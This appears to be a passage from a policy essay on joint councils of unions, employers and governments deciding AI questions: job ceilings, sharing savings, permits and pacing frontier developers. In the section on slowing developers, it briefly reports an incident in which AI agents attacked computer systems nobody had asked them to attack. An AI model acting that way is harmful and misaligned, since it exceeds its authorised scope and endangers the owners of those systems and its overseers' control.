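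The first results are modest. Members chose trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity as their five themes. They discussed trust first and agreed to write guidance on good practice, as Rishworth told the *Australian Industry Group PIR Conference*. Employers have also produced guidance, which the Business Council of Australia's *Business Council launches guide to help businesses adopt AI responsibly* presents as a way to build workers' trust and raise productivity. Firms are not legally required to follow either set of guidance.

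Unions have kept asking Parliament for more. In November 2026 the ACTU's new secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told a parliamentary committee that workers had little control over how employers introduced AI. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that she called for a regulator with enforcement powers. *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union told the same inquiry that the introduction of AI was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric". The ACTU evidently does not expect the forum to be enough, although seven months is a short time to judge it by.

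Unlike an Italian syndicate, the ACTU is free to criticise the minister who chairs the forum. But elected governments sometimes remove union leaders too. In 2024, after allegations of corruption and criminal links, Australia put the construction division of the CFMEU, a large union, under an outside administrator. Rishworth said that more than 180 staff had since gone, along with the whole elected leadership of three state branches. The government had a serious reason, and the measure applied to only one division of one union.

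### Singapore's closer partnership

Singapore has had a National Wages Council of employers, unions and government since 1972. The council issues annual wage guidelines, which employers do not have to follow. The three sides have also agreed official advice on redundancies, which asks firms to cut jobs only as a last resort and to consult the union early. The law requires less. An employer with at least ten staff must notify the Ministry of Manpower when it makes anyone redundant, but does not need the ministry's approval.

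Some joint recommendations do become binding. Committees of unions, employers and officials propose wage scales for low-paid work such as cleaning and security, and the government has made these scales a condition of a company's licence, so a firm that pays less can lose the right to operate. The committees still only advise, but the government usually adopts their advice and can easily enforce it. A government could enforce an agreement on notice or retraining for AI in the same way, at least in industries that need a licence.

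The National Trades Union Congress, which includes nearly all of Singapore's unions, runs joint training committees in more than 2,000 companies. These committees plan how workers will learn to use new technology. They give the Congress a role inside firms that the Italian syndicates lacked for most of the fascist period.

The congress's independence is less certain. It has a formal partnership with the party that has governed since 1959, and several of its leaders have served as cabinet ministers. Legal strikes have almost disappeared, and the last one took place in 1986. Nwulu and Adepoju call the system "state-directed". It lies somewhere between Schmitter's societal and state corporatism, since workers can join unions freely but the unions rarely confront the government. This probably makes agreement quicker, but also makes it hard to tell how much workers would have demanded from a stronger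 position.

### Italy's observatory

In 2025, Italy created an observatory on AI at work within its labour ministry. Article 12 of law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) tasks it with defining a strategy for AI at work, monitoring the effects on employment and identifying the industries most affected. The ministry issued the founding decree in December (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025).

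Two days later the ministry issued guidelines on using AI at work, which the observatory is to keep up to date. According to the decree from the Ministero del Lavoro, they are meant to promote informed adoption while protecting workers' rights. In February 2026 the labour minister, Marina Calderone, said she was about to appoint the observatory's members, led by Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and AI ethics specialist. She described the observatory as a tool for adapting contracts and training, according to Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026).

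The observatory can recommend and monitor, but it cannot stop a firm from installing an AI system or settle a dispute about one. The enforceable part of the law is Article 11, which requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, in line with existing rules on automated decisions. A worker can insist on that information whatever the observatory recommends.

Italy also has an older council of unions, employers and experts, the National Council for Economics and Labour (CNEL). The postwar constitution provides for CNEL, which is the republic's nearest equivalent to the National Council of Corporations but can only advise and propose laws. CNEL put forward ideas for the new body in *Osservazioni e proposte in merito all’Osservatorio sull’adozione di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), two months before the law passed.

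### What unions have won directly

Unions have obtained firmer terms from companies than from any of these public bodies. How firm depends largely on what they could withhold.

The American union federation AFL-CIO signed a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023. The company agreed to share information about AI trends with unions and to use workers' views in developing its products. It also promised to stay neutral if workers covered by the agreement tried to unionise. Developers rarely deal directly with unions whose members they mostly do not employ. But the partnership does not limit what Microsoft sells or how its customers use those products.

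Microsoft accepted a stricter duty towards its own employees. Its video-game subsidiary ZeniMax agreed to notify the Communications Workers of America when AI might affect union members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. The union could win these terms because ZeniMax was both the employer and part of a company that develops AI. An insurance clerk whose employer buys the same technology has no right to notice or bargaining from Microsoft.

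Hollywood's writers and actors won protections on AI by going on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. Under the writers' agreement, studios may not treat AI output as literary material, so using it cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given came from AI. The actors' agreement requires consent and payment for digital copies of performers. If a studio wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

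Neither agreement bans AI. Writers may use it if the studio consents, and the two sides left open whether studios could train models on writers' scripts. The agreements lasted about three years, and both guilds renewed them in 2026. Short terms suit a technology that changes quickly, because a union can renegotiate clauses that no longer work. They also give studios regular chances to weaken the AI protections, which last only as long as the guilds can still strike.

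After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may add some semi-automated cranes but must also add workers. These dockers kept a say over the equipment itself, whereas West Coast dockers in 1960 sold their work rules for a fixed sum. They could do this because a stoppage quickly halts a large share of the country's trade and a port cannot move abroad. An accounting firm, by contrast, can send its work to another office or country within days.

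Most unions have made less progress. In a survey by UNI Europa, the federation of European service unions, 20 per cent of respondents had a collective agreement that dealt with AI, and 42 per cent reported talks with employers. Unions already active on AI may have been more likely to answer, which would make the true shares lower. Agreements can also range from a promise to consult to a guarantee of jobs, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many workers have real protection.

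### China's single union

China has a form of state corporatism today. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which works under the leadership of the Communist Party, is the only legal union organisation and has about 300 million members. A higher level of the federation must approve each new branch. Employers with a union pay the federation 2 per cent of their wage bill, and managers often hold office in its workplace branches. The constitution has not protected the right to strike since 1982.

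These rules closely resemble the Italian law of 1926. The federation has a legal right to be consulted, but the most visible resistance to AI dismissals has come from individual workers who went to arbitration and then to court.

In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company switched to automated collection of map data and dismissed a worker who had done that job. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract with notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. The company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators and judges disagreed, because the company had chosen to adopt AI. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case publicised in 2026. After AI took over a worker's tasks, his employer offered him another post with a 40 per cent pay cut and dismissed him when he refused.

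A Chinese employer that dismisses someone unlawfully must generally pay twice the normal severance of one month's wages per year of service. Someone with ten years' service would receive 20 months' pay instead of 10. The rulings therefore make it more expensive to replace existing staff, as severance pay did in the layoff model, where it slowed automation. Firms can still leave posts empty when people retire or resign.

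The rulings also do not formally bind other Chinese courts, although officials publicise such cases to guide them. The government encourages judges to protect these workers, but it is also urging companies to adopt AI throughout the economy. If it decided that adoption mattered more, it could change the guidance, and workers would have no independent union to oppose the change.

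## Four AI decisions put to such a body

Australia's forum and Italy's observatory can only advise. Suppose a government went further and let a joint body of developers, employing firms, elected workers' representatives and officials make binding decisions. It might set a yearly ceiling on the jobs AI replaces, divide the gains from AI, issue permits, or hold developers to an agreement to build stronger models more slowly. Five questions apply to each of these:

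1. Are all the people who bear the cost at the table?
2. Can the body learn the facts?
3. Can it enforce its decision?
4. What happens if one side captures it?
5. Would a tax, a law or bargaining inside each company do better?

### A yearly ceiling on call-centre jobs

Call centres seem an obvious place to try a ceiling. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg cites an estimate that 86 per cent of customer service tasks have high potential for automation. The software company Salesforce said in 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs.

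Suppose no firm may replace more than 5 per cent of its call-centre jobs with AI in a year. One firm has 1,000 agents and wants AI to do the work of 300. In this invented example, an agent costs 40,000 dollars a year at home and 16,000 abroad, and AI does the same work for 12,000.

| What the firm does | Jobs moved to AI | Jobs moved abroad | Jobs left at home | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
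| Automates with no ceiling | 300 | 0 | 700 | $8.4 million |
| Keeps to the ceiling | 50 | 0 | 950 | $1.4 million |
| Keeps to the ceiling and moves work abroad | 50 | 250 | 700 | $7.4 million |

In the last case the firm obeys the rule, but workers in its home country lose as many jobs as they would have without the rule. A year later the foreign contractor can replace its 250 agents with AI, because the ceiling does not apply abroad.

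The pay gap makes this a serious risk. Rogelberg gives monthly pay of about $243 to $1,948 for call-centre workers in the Philippines, against an American average of about $2,866. Philippine call centres nearly doubled their workforce between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. But AT&T plans to bring customer service jobs back to the United States by 2027, according to *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027* (Keith, 2026).

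The council could count jobs sent abroad towards the ceiling. The firm would then need six years to remove 300 jobs and would give up 21 million dollars in savings, or 28,000 dollars for each extra year of work the ceiling preserves. An agent who could soon find another job might prefer the money.

It is hard to count the workers AI has replaced. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies handle more calls and hire more people. If a firm doubles its calls and keeps the same staff, the council would have to decide whether AI had replaced anyone. Agents could at least report which calls come back to a person.

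The council would include home agents and their employers, but not the foreign agents, job-seekers or customers whom the ceiling also affects. If employers captured the council, they could set the ceiling above anything they planned to do, or use the ceiling against a new competitor that relied on AI from the start. If current staff captured the council, they could accept a hiring freeze in return for keeping their own jobs.

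A law could protect customers more simply. MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) describes a California bill that would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to let callers speak to a human, though that person could still work abroad, in Manila for example. A ceiling would work better for jobs that have to stay in the country, such as hospital reception, and even there it should be temporary.

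### Sharing the savings

Now suppose there is no ceiling and the same firm saves 8.4 million dollars a year by automating 300 jobs with AI. The table compares three ways of sharing the savings, again with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Jobs lost | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A year's pay for each dismissed agent | 300 | $12 million, once |
| A four-day week at five days' pay | 125 | $7 million a year |
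| A 3 per cent levy on what the firm spends on AI | 300 | $108,000 a year |

The firm would recover the severance pay in about 17 months. The four-day week keeps 175 jobs because the remaining work requires 700 people on a five-day week but 875 on a four-day week. Keeping those jobs uses up most of the saving, but the firm is still 1.4 million dollars a year better off than before AI. Under Italy's forty-hour week of 1934, by contrast, workers paid for the new jobs through lower weekly wages.

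A firm can afford the four-day week only while it keeps the savings from automation. If rivals use their savings to cut prices, the firm has to cut its prices too and can no longer pay for the shorter week. Binding extension would help by making every domestic firm in the industry offer the same terms.

Ramamurti, a former White House economic official, points out in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that workers want different things. Some would accept more AI in return for higher pay, others would prefer a four-day week, and some would be glad just to lose the dull parts of the job. He suggests bargaining over AI across whole industries where few people have a union, such as finance and programming. His model is California's Fast Food Council, which includes representatives of employers and workers and can set binding standards on wages, conditions and safety.

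Such a body could enforce decisions about hours and severance fairly easily, because payroll records show both. If severance were due whatever the reason for dismissal, nobody would have to prove that AI caused it, and a firm that moved the work abroad would have to pay as well. Savings from AI are harder to check, because the council would need to see what the firm pays for AI and how much human work remains.

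The levy in the example raises only 360 dollars a year for each lost job. A national levy would raise more for each displaced worker, because it would also tax AI that replaces nobody. A bill in the House of Representatives would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens (the small units of text that models process) or their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would start at 2 per cent on tokens and 3 per cent on revenue, and rise with unemployment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models.

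Tax-funded support can reach people whom an industry agreement leaves out, including those firms never hire. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a Senate bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped. A council and a tax can also work together. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund", and the head of the American Federation of Teachers praised it for "bringing labor and workers to the table", according to his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

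Capture would do less damage here than in the other three cases. Employers might push severance down, or current staff might neglect future recruits, but neither could keep a competitor out of the market. Both sides could also correct a bad bargain in the next round of talks.

### Permits for AI systems and data centres

A permit power would repeat the part of the Italian system that worked worst. If an insurer wanted to install a claims system that would let it cut premiums by 5 per cent, any rivals on the council would have an obvious reason to call the system premature.

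The workers' side might agree with the established firms, since both could gain by refusing the permit. The Italian workers' confederation backed new factories for the jobs, but an AI system usually threatens jobs. Customers who wanted the cheaper insurance would have no vote. AI permits could therefore be even easier to capture than the Italian ones.

Brookings reports that some American states are considering weaker measures, bills that would make employers assess the effect on jobs before they install new technology. Workers' representatives could improve such an assessment even without the power to block the system. In 2025 Illinois went further and banned AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. The ban is blunt, but it treats every employer alike and gives none of them a say over a rival.

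Permits for dangerous models are a separate issue, because their purpose is public safety. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still give the government this power. Employers and unions have no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so independent testers would be more useful than a joint council.

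Data centres affect local residents and electricity customers most, but neither group would have a seat on the body. Refusing a new data centre would do little for office workers, since their employers can buy computing power elsewhere, but it could greatly benefit companies that already have data centres.

Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts of spare electricity. One company gets permits for 800 but builds facilities that use only 200. A rival that needs 300 is turned away, although 800 megawatts are still unused. Large Italian firms left permits for new factories unused in much the same way. A deposit and a two-year time limit would make it expensive to hold unused permits, and an auction would at least make companies pay for the capacity they reserved.

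A joint body could usefully propose standard conditions for every data centre, such as a minimum number of apprentices. An independent authority should decide each application using published tests, with none of the applicant's competitors on the panel.

### Slowing the developers

Slowing AI developers (capability pacing) does not necessarily slow automation (automation pacing). If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, a call centre could go on replacing workers with the models already on sale.

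The case for capability pacing rests mainly on safety. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that developers needed time for their safety work to catch up.

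In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay, from November to January, will last at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began.

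The forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks their model slightly understates the effect. Other research at the company continues during the delay. They expect more from a waiting period before a developer can use a stronger new model to help build the next one. If such a rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, their median estimates are:

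| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, but office workers would gain at most a few months from the longer period, which is little time to retrain. Anyone who mainly wants to protect jobs would do better to bargain with employers.

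A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, much as a firm in the layoff model loses out if it alone stops automating. But almost everyone could suffer from a dangerous AI model, and a council of employers and unions would represent only some of those people. The council would also depend on developers for most of the facts, as the Italian ministry depended on industrialists. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with this because they would have roughly the same access as employees, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

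At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. No union signed it, and a union's signature would have made it more representative but not enforceable.

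### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

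The suit relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. Those statements are weaker evidence than a signed limit on training. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between the companies. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

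Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for a waiver to begin. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", suggesting that they wanted protection from competitors.

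Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted official guidance. Companies could, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask in advance whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for a ban on competitive bidding among professional engineers.

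Guidance could let companies share test results or agree on how to report incidents. Miller, a lawyer writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already allows more of this than the debate suggests. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their products is much riskier, because it restricts the main thing they compete on.

A law that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying a public rule instead of a private deal. But the government would have to write the rule itself. Otherwise, like Italy's sugar-beet growers and refiners, developers could privately settle the limit first. The leading developers might choose a limit that they already met but smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

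Amodei suggests two safeguards that would limit the damage from a weak federal law. States should usually be free to set stricter rules, and companies that follow the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Firms and countries outside the agreement

Outsiders weaken some rules much more than others. Severance pay is hard to escape because it applies to the dismissal, wherever the work goes next. A tax on AI companies is easier to avoid because an employer could download an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, and run it on its own computers. A ceiling on replaced jobs would still apply to that employer, whoever made the model.

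Of the four decisions, capability pacing is the most vulnerable to what outsiders do. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers slowed down and others did not, employers could switch to foreign or open-weight models, and the danger from powerful AI would come from elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. A waiting period that delayed full automation of AI research by two months would fit within the American lead. Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports other ways of restraining China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. A national council of employers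 and unions could do little to bring about such a deal.

### Is a joint body worth the trouble?

The best argument for such a body is that it would give workers a real part in decisions that could eliminate their jobs. A minister can impose a tax on their behalf, but only their elected representatives can accept a particular trade, such as more AI in exchange for a shorter working week. Workers also know things that managers miss. Brookings quotes Thomas Kochan of MIT, who calls their contribution to new technology "giving wisdom to the machine".

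An agreement may also last longer if both sides gain from it. Brookings cites paid apprenticeships, which both American parties support because they benefit employers and workers. Neither employers nor workers have much reason to ask the next government to abolish such a scheme. But mutual gain offers limited protection, and Ireland's pacts collapsed when the money ran out in 2009.

Joint bodies are slow, however. A 60-day waiting period could begin and end between two meetings of Australia's forum, and many Italian firms started building before the ministry had decided on their permits. A council can spend several months negotiating severance terms that will last three years, but it must decide faster what to do about a dangerous model.

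It can also protect the firms and workers who already have seats. Giving seats to consumers and job-seekers would help, but it is hard to find anyone who can speak for people who have not yet applied for a job. Keeping the body out of decisions about who may enter the market is safer.

On these grounds, the four decisions rank as follows:

| Rank | Decision | What a joint body could do | What others should do |
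|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dividing the gains | Negotiate hours, severance and retraining for a whole industry | Parliament sets taxes and benefits for people outside it |
| 2 | A ceiling on replaced jobs | Set notice periods and a temporary limit where work cannot move abroad | Inspectors check the records |
| 3 | Permits | Propose training conditions that apply to every applicant | An independent authority decides each application |
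| 4 | Slower capability growth | Question developers in public and report likely effects on work | Governments set limits and negotiate abroad; evaluators check compliance |

The order of the last two is debatable. Permits carry the greater risk of capture, but workers at least know something about the systems their employers want to install. Workers and most employers know far less about how to train a model safely. Slowing the developers may still be the most important of the four decisions, which is a good reason to give it to a body that can act quickly and understands the risks.
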